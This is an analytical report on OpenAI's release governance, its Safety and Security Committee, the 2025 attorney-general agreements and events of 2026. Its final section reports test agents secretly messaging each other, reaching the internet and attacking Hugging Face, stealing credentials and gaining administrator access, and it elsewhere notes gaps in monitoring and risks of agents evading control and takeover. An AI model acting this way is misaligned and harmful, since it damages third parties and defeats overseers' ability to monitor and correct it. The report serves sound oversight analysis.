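OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, sets out the steps the company follows before releasing a model. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

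OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and then needs safeguards during development as well.

A release decision goes through these steps:

1. **Tests.** Staff run automated tests on every model the rules cover, which includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
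2. **Threshold.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for more demanding tests, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.
3. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
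4. **Decision.** The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.
5. **Oversight.** The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.
6. **Publication.** For major releases, OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons for going ahead, and may redact sensitive details.

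OpenAI (2025) said it created the advisory group to provide "structured oversight and decision making", but the group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Under OpenAI's rules, the group cannot "filibuster", so management can act without its advice. The rules also call for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

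Suppose tests show that a new model could help attackers break into well-protected computer systems. The advisory group recommends another month of work on safeguards, but Altman thinks the existing ones are good enough. He can release the model anyway. Only the committee and the board could stop him, and they would first have to learn of the disagreement.

### Intervening after management has decided

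The committee can vote to delay a release, but OpenAI does not need its consent to go ahead. This matters most when directors disagree. Suppose all four members of the September 2024 committee attend a meeting and Delaware's default voting rule applies, so that any motion needs three votes. If they split two against two, the release could go ahead, whereas a rule requiring consent would block it. The same is true if the committee doesn't meet in time.

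The framework sets no deadline for briefing the committee and no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the release. Directors might therefore hear about a problem only after the company has promised the model to customers and set a launch date. They would then have to justify an expensive delay, although a few weeks earlier they could have asked for another test at little cost. After the release they could do even less. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

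There are good arguments for leaving the decision with management. OpenAI releases models often, and part-time directors may not have time to approve each one. Having a single decision-maker also makes it clear who is responsible. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) adds that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect a board to catch their mistakes.

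But these arguments are not reasons to deny the committee guaranteed time to act. OpenAI could require executives to send the committee both reports and the advisory group's recommendation, then wait a few days before releasing a model that had reached High or Critical. The chief executive would still make the decision, and the directors would not have to study every minor update.

The possibility of an objection may also influence executives before they decide. If they expect the committee to reject a weak Safeguards Report, they have a reason to improve it first. This effect depends on executives believing that the committee will notice a weak report and act on it.

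### Relying on management for information

Under the September 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models and on problems that appear after release. The framework also lets the committee require information from management. This is better than waiting for executives to volunteer it, but directors need to know enough about a problem to ask for the right document.

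The advisory group sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, and the framework does not require anyone to copy them to the committee. Any employee, though, may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI keeps records of the group's reasoning, so the committee could demand them. Sending them to the committee automatically would be simple and would show directors where the chief executive had overruled the group.

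Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can mislead its overseers, deliberately or by accident, by withholding facts, emphasising favourable ones, sending documents late or burying the important part in a long report. They regard internal auditors and outside assessors as the most objective sources, and advise overseers to check several sources against one another.

OpenAI's history gives the committee reason to follow that advice. The directors who dismissed Altman said they could not trust what he told them. Executives can also make honest mistakes. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.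 If directors had asked about the model beforehand, executives would probably have given them the same underestimate.

The committee has some ways to get information without relying on executives. OpenAI said in 2024 that its members would meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, who may be franker than their bosses. However, these staff still work for the company, and executives can reorganise their teams. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

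Outside assessors may offer a better check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work will help the committee most if they can take concerns directly to its members and the committee can ask them to investigate questions management has not suggested.

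### What has changed since April 2025

OpenAI's process for approving a release had changed little by November 2026, when Stokel-Walker reported that Altman or a delegate still decided whether a model was safe enough to release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had applied the existing thresholds to Astra, the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

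OpenAI published a second set of rules on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. For release decisions, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers back to the 2025 procedure.

The committee's part in writing the rules seems weaker than OpenAI first suggested. In September 2024, OpenAI promised a single safety and security framework that the committee would approve, with criteria for successful launches. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and management decides whether to adopt them. Under the 2026 rules, OpenAI presents important changes to the committee "for oversight". The list of who may propose changes includes the advisory group, several department heads and senior executives,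 but not the committee.

The committee may have approved these documents anyway, and the 2024 promise may have concerned a different document. Even so, approval would be more useful than a presentation, because the thresholds determine which models need extra safeguards, and whoever sets them influences many later decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards without the committee's consent if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the competitor.

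Critics have questioned how much these rules bind OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. The framework does require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had not yet written the standard that the model would have to meet.

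The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap, because the power to delay a release cannot prevent harm from a model that OpenAI is still testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promises a new version of the framework that will cover both training and release. It had meanwhile paused some training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

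OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of part-time directors could not work that fast, so its job during training would be to decide who may stop a run, check that they can, and review what happened afterwards.

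OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so managers under pressure to train a model quickly have a reason to exempt work they consider low-risk. Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought carried the highest risk and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The committee would need its own technical advice to judge whether an exemption was sensible.

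OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a stricter internal procedure. Before continuing a major reinforcement learning run, a company would have to explain in writing why it considered the run safe. Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

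OpenAI has begun to put the proposals into practice. A veto would give these managers a power that the Safety Advisory Group lacks over releases, but they still work for the chief executive, who could replace any manager who used it too often. The proposal would be stronger if OpenAI had to tell the committee about every veto and every attempt to overturn one.

### Which features of a strong committee OpenAI has

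Schuett and colleagues examined how AI companies could design ethics boards, which they define as groups set up to promote ethical behaviour in a company. They see no single best design, but discuss several features that affect whether a board can reduce risk. In 2023, the only AI ethics board they found that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

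OpenAI's committee has an advantage over most of the groups in the study because its members are directors, not just advisers. The table shows how the features apply to OpenAI's 2024 announcement and its later rules.

| Feature | Why it matters | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding power | Management cannot ignore a decision | Present: the committee gained a power to delay in 2024 and an explicit power to halt in 2025 |
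| Members outside management | Executives do not judge their own decisions | Present since September 2024 |
| Access to information | Members can check what executives tell them | Partly present: the committee can demand reports, but mostly from management |
| Own staff and budget | Members can commission their own analysis | Unknown |
| Enough time | Members can study difficult cases | Unknown |
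| Right to call urgent meetings | Members can act before a release | Unknown |
| Protected tenure | Members can refuse without losing their seats | Absent from the 2024 announcement and the framework |
| Published decisions | Outsiders can see whether the company complied | Absent for decisions on releases |

Staff matter to the committee because its members have other jobs. Kolter headed a university department when he became chair, and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They have to judge long technical reports written by people who work on the models every day. Even two or three analysts who reported to the committee could look for missing tests and prepare questions before a briefing. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would consult outside security experts, including the former officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but it did not say whether the September committee could hire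 its own.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can pressure a board by threatening to withhold funds. Meta reduced this risk for its Oversight Board, which had an annual budget of $20 million, by giving money to a trust several years in advance. OpenAI's committee needs far less money because it does not handle appeals from users. The OpenAI Foundation could pay the committee's costs directly, so that the committee would not depend on executives at the business.

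The power to make binding decisions is also of little use if a company does not tell its overseers what it is planning. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Resigning can embarrass a company, but it also removes the people who objected, so it is a poor substitute for seeing plans early.

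Protection from removal best distinguishes a real check on executives from one that lasts only while they tolerate it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company remove members only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of a decision they made. OpenAI announced no such protection in 2024. Altman sits on the board but could not remove Kolter by himself. A board majority can usually change a committee's membership, so five of the nine directors in September 2024 could have replaced the entire committee after an unwelcome decision, unless OpenAI had an unpublished rule against it.

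Giving members a fixed term and allowing their removal only for misconduct or neglect would help. It would also make a weak or stubborn member harder to replace, so the term should be short enough for the board to correct a bad choice. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. However, a member who wants another term may avoid upsetting the people who decide on reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

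OpenAI publishes management's reasons for releasing a model, but its rules do not require the safety committee to publish what it asked for, whether it disagreed or whether executives changed their plans as a result. Some details have to stay secret, since a full account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. The committee could still report each year how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had delayed and how often management had overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders could then see whether the committee was using its powers while learning almost nothing about the models.

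## What the attorneys general required in 2025

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee and could have weakened it by majority vote. Doing so became harder in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, set conditions for a restructuring that OpenAI wanted.

### Why two states had a say

A charity has no owners to object if its directors give away its assets, so state law makes attorneys general responsible for protecting those assets. Two of them could claim that authority over OpenAI because its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California.

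Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. Because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people, benefits everyone, Attorney General Jennings was representing "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A California law on charitable trusts makes that state's attorney general mainly responsible for supervising the trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General (2025) cites this law in the California memorandum as the basis for his role.

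The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of OpenAI's business. Either attorney general could have sued if the directors seemed ready to give up that control for too little or in a way that went against the nonprofit's purpose, and even a weak lawsuit could have delayed the deal. OpenAI therefore wanted both attorneys general to promise not to object, and they asked for commitments in return.

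### How the plan changed

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. Under the plan OpenAI set out that December, the new corporation would run the entire business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

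In an April 2025 open letter to the two attorneys general, the Not For Private Gain campaign argued that control over AGI was so central to OpenAI's purpose that the nonprofit could not give it up without breaching its duty to the public. On 5 May OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign, so the officials may not have been the only reason for the change.

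In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that under the revised plan, directors of the new corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into its charter. The agreement governing the existing company already contained such a duty. OpenAI (2025) defended itself in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, saying that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". By October it had accepted a duty to put the mission first, but only for decisions about safety and security.

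The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the result.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and oversees safety |
| Mission ahead of profit | On everything | No | On safety and security only |
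| Oversight by attorneys general | Of the business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 commitments |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a possible later award of shares |

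OpenAI gave up less of its earlier structure than it had proposed, but more than its critics wanted, including the caps on investors' returns. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California memorandum, dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day. The two documents match on nearly every point, but only California's requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

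| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Only the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | As long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N |
| Safety decisions | Directors of the business consider only the mission, never shareholders' returns | No end date; the rule is part of OpenAI Group's charter |
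| Safety and Security Committee | It stays in the nonprofit and can halt a release | No end date; California gets notice of material changes to its authority |
| Committee's chair | The chair is not a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board and committee meetings | No end date |
| Nonprofit-only director | At least one Foundation director besides the chair stays off OpenAI Group's board | In place within a year; no minimum term |
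| Resources | OpenAI Group supplies staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end the contract |

Class N shares work much like the Class T shares that let Anthropic's trust elect directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. The board must also approve any new class of shares that can vote on directors, except for some shares that OpenAI Group issues in acquisitions.

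Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's charter that shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors, though shareholders need a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a dismissal, the others would need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares (67 ÷ 74). At the October 2025 shareholdings, they would need Microsoft's support. The danger to the Foundation's control is small for now, but it will grow if OpenAI Group issues new shares and the Foundation's 26 per cent stake shrinks.

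Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance competing interests, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to do so when deciding safety or security questions. Neither document defines "safety" or "security". Delaying a model because its safeguards need another month of work is clearly a safety decision, but signing a contract that promises customers the model by a certain date may count as ordinary business, even though it makes a later delay much more expensive. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

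The committee can halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own tests. For example, the Preparedness Framework doesn't require extra safeguards for a model that falls just below its High threshold, but the committee can still demand them or stop the release. Management sets the thresholds, so without this term it could limit the committee's power by raising them.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found that much of the arrangement was unchanged. Both accounts are accurate but understate the change, because OpenAI had now made its promise to two attorneys general who could take the company to court.

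The memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, which may go further than OpenAI's published rules. The company may need the committee's consent before each major release, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the committee has to step in to stop one. But the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with earlier practice, which suggests that little changed. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Bonta's office is entitled to the contract, so he should know which reading is right.

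The term on resources could solve the committee's lack of staff. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for analysts, computing power and access to unreleased models, and OpenAI Group would have to provide them free of charge. In September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive.

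At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. But a board that thinks of the nonprofit this way is unlikely to ask for a team of safety analysts.

### Notice, time limits and enforcement

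OpenAI must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of these changes:

- a change in who controls OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, including the right to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must contain all the material facts, and the 21-day period does not begin until it does. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal, and the Foundation pays for them. Without these terms, a company could send a vague letter and complete the change before anyone understood it.

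The attorney general cannot veto changes, though. To stop one, he has to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to intervene. The 21-day rule does not cover the committee. OpenAI must give "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority, but there is no minimum period. Nothing requires OpenAI to tell the public about these changes.

Bonta's office is also entitled to meet twice a year with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and every quarter with senior people from the business. OpenAI does not have to make the Safety and Security Committee available, so an attorney general who wanted to know whether its members felt ignored would have to ask for a separate meeting.

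Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The text lists no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to decide how OpenAI should remedy a breach. Bonta kept all his other legal rights, and his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. Not For Private Gain quotes an interview in which Jennings said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

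This is better protection than most board committees have, but it is slow. A court might well stop a planned change of control, which takes weeks to arrange, but could do little about an unsafe model that OpenAI had already released. In practice, the officials rely on the committee to make urgent decisions and can only check afterwards whether its members did their duty.

### Kolter and Christiano

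The memorandum named Kolter as the committee's chair at the time of the restructuring, which made him the first director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add another. It had said in its account of its structure that a second Foundation director would "transition" off OpenAI Group's board, which implied that an existing director would give up a seat. Instead, it recruited a new director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline.

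Christiano joined both the board and the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) from 2017 to 2021. He did early work on training models with human feedback, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later helped the US government test advanced models.

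Christiano's reasons for joining were unusually critical for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these were personal estimates.

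Two arguments support Christiano's concern. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research, and each improvement would then give companies more and better automated researchers, so progress could accelerate very quickly. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which may teach some to evade human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thought a director could help OpenAI reduce the danger. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

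In November he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also called for a pause in work on better training algorithms, which he thinks AI companies cannot yet protect from thieves. He estimated that the companies would need months to improve their security. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he did not reveal what other directors thought.

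These remarks are good evidence that joining the board has not made Christiano more cautious about publicly contradicting OpenAI's executives. They are weaker evidence about his influence, because the company's business depends on the work he wants to pause.

His government job creates a conflict of interest. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US Department of Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. He has promised to stay out of government work on OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. Financial News (2026) reports suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation.

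The recusal addresses the most obvious danger, that a director of OpenAI might help the government judge OpenAI or its competitors. It also deprives the government of an experienced evaluator. The announcement did not cover what he may already know about competitors' models from his earlier testing. None of this gives him a reason to be lenient with OpenAI's executives, so the conflict is more of a problem for the government than for the committee.

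### What two votes can do

Adding Christiano raised the number of nonprofit-only directors without reducing the number who serve on both boards.

| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | Nonprofit-only | Share on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| October 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The overlap between the two boards grew at first because the two bankers who joined in July 2026 took seats on both. After a year under the agreements, it was only 6 percentage points lower than at the start.

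To remove an OpenAI Group director who keeps pressing for hasty releases, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine people who serve on both boards, and that director is one of the nine. They also could not appoint a director, replace the chief executive or block a change to the committee's powers by themselves.

Kolter and Christiano have much more influence within the committee. It had four members before Christiano arrived, so if nobody else has joined or left, it now has five, and the two need only one more vote for a majority. This is probably the most important effect of Christiano's appointment. Previously, Kolter was the only member without a seat on OpenAI Group's board and needed two colleagues to vote with him.

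The other Foundation directors could respond by changing the committee's membership, since the memorandum does not protect individual members. However, the committee's chair must be a nonprofit-only director. If the board removed Kolter as chair, it would have to appoint Christiano, recruit someone else or persuade one of the nine directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board to leave that board. This requirement makes a stubborn chair harder to replace, though the attorneys general may not have intended that effect.

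Kolter and Christiano can also act without winning a vote, because both attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as observers. They can ask questions, warn other directors and raise problems with the committee early. Kolter's access is more secure because the memorandum guarantees the committee's chair the right to observe board meetings and receive all the information that OpenAI Group's directors regularly get. OpenAI announced Christiano's observer seat, but the memorandum does not mention one for him.

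### The argument over the overlap

OpenAI says the two boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. The best argument for the overlap is that foundation directors who also run the business see its budgets, contracts and launch plans months before an outside board would. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they could not learn what was going on. Both boards also have the same legal duties on safety, so a director who sits on both does not formally have to choose between the mission and shareholders on safety questions.

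Critics doubt that directors can separate the two roles so neatly. Not For Private Gain warns that this would be hard even for conscientious people. A director might approve an ambitious sales target for the business and then, as a Foundation director, have to consider delaying the model needed to meet it. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

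The agreements do little to protect the Foundation's independence. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties, but OpenAI Group's own compliance chief helps provide it. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

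The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It owns about a quarter of the business and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could push the committee to favour speed. However, the stake also funds the Foundation's charitable work, and a smaller stake would not have made a director's job on the committee any easier.

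The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, takes the harshest view. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step. Calling it last-minute is a little unfair, since OpenAI appointed him weeks before the deadline and chose a more outspoken director than it had to. The appointment came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, though, when OpenAI needed to reassure people about safety.

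Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called nonprofit control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The old board tried to impose them when it dismissed Altman, but most of its members then lost their seats.

The Foundation's exclusive right to appoint directors could protect a weak board. Foundation directors choose their own successors and appoint OpenAI Group's board, which consists mostly of themselves. Not For Private Gain points out that if a majority cares more about the business than the mission, the right mainly shields those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk.

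Judged by the six questions for telling packing from repair, the attorneys general mainly strengthened the committee's powers and gave outsiders a way to enforce them. They did not revisit who chose the directors. Everyone on the Foundation's board in October 2025 kept a seat, and those directors could select the next nonprofit-only member without consulting either state. They selected Christiano, but they could also have picked someone who would never vote against them.

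Outsiders cannot easily tell how well OpenAI is keeping its promises. Not For Private Gain examined the 20 commitments shortly before Christiano's appointment:

| Assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain, or deadline not yet reached | 3 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

OpenAI has since met one of those deadlines by appointing Christiano. The three potential breaches concern whether OpenAI puts the mission first on safety, whether the Foundation has enough resources, and whether OpenAI Group's directors are independent. The campaigners mostly use "presumed" where they found neither signs of a breach nor confirmation of compliance. For example, there is no public information about how often the required meetings with the attorneys general take place. The campaign opposed the restructuring and may judge OpenAI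 strictly, but the company could answer many of its doubts by publishing a few documents.

### Who can sue

The two attorneys general have the clearest right to go to court. Bonta can enforce the memorandum, and both can act against Foundation directors who neglect the nonprofit's purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, this could include directors who keep an unsuitable person on OpenAI Group's board, or committee members who allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

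The Foundation could also enforce its contracts with OpenAI Group, such as those on resources and the committee's approval right. But the Foundation's board would decide whether to sue, and nine of its eleven directors are also directors of OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group's shareholders can sue its directors too, but have little reason to do so for favouring profit. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so employees, users and campaigners cannot sue under it.

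As a founder and donor, Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He asked that damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and that Altman be removed from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company. When the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

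The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The verdict did not establish that OpenAI had honoured its charitable purpose or that the 2025 agreements were adequate. A future breach of those agreements would be a new event, so a lawsuit over it would not necessarily fail because of delay, as Musk's did. A private plaintiff would still have to show a right to sue, which the attorneys general already have.

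Enforcement therefore depends heavily on two state offices that have many other duties. The current attorneys general have promised to watch OpenAI closely, but their successors may be less interested. The California memorandum has no expiry date, but a future attorney general could end it at any time with OpenAI's written consent, and its terms do not require them to involve a court or the public.

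## What the rebuilt committee did in 2026

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can refuse executives is its chair Zico Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He recalled no pushback from the company.

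The committee made those requests, so it did not approve everything. But the campaigners found no details about when or why the committee made them, and a two-day pause to finish a test is very different from a two-month pause that the chief executive opposes. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that its requests were easy to meet.

Both delays came before the most difficult decisions of 2026, which began in July.

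| When | What happened | The committee's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reorganises its safety teams | None |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Oversees the investigation afterwards |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | None |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
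| November | OpenAI admits outside assessors | Will receive at least one assessor's full findings |

### Departures and team closures

In early July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays Wired's reporting. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had just put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

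The *OpenAI Report Card* counts that month's reported closure of the Preparedness team as OpenAI's fourth closure of a safety team in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. OpenAI disputes the reported closure.

Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to influence launches earlier and more directly. That is a reasonable aim, and people who work alongside model developers may notice problems sooner. But the committee depends on candid information from safety staff, who now report to someone responsible for research as well as safety. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so it could have asked for a say in the reorganisation, but there is no public sign that it did.

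### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with routine tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. The company ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what followed:

- **12 May.** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin leaving one another messages on an improvised message board.
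- **27 June.** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to erase the message board.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumes the tests. The agents find another way to communicate, reach the internet and attack Hugging Face over a weekend.
- **21 July.** OpenAI discloses the attack.

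About 700 agents took part. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it used only internally. It has since deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026).

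The committee's power over releases did not apply to a model in internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the finished version of a model and so could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development.

The committee's wider duty to oversee safety practices did apply. Its members could have asked why OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests, or who had to approve the restart on 7 July. Not For Private Gain leaves open whether anyone told them about the earlier warning signs.

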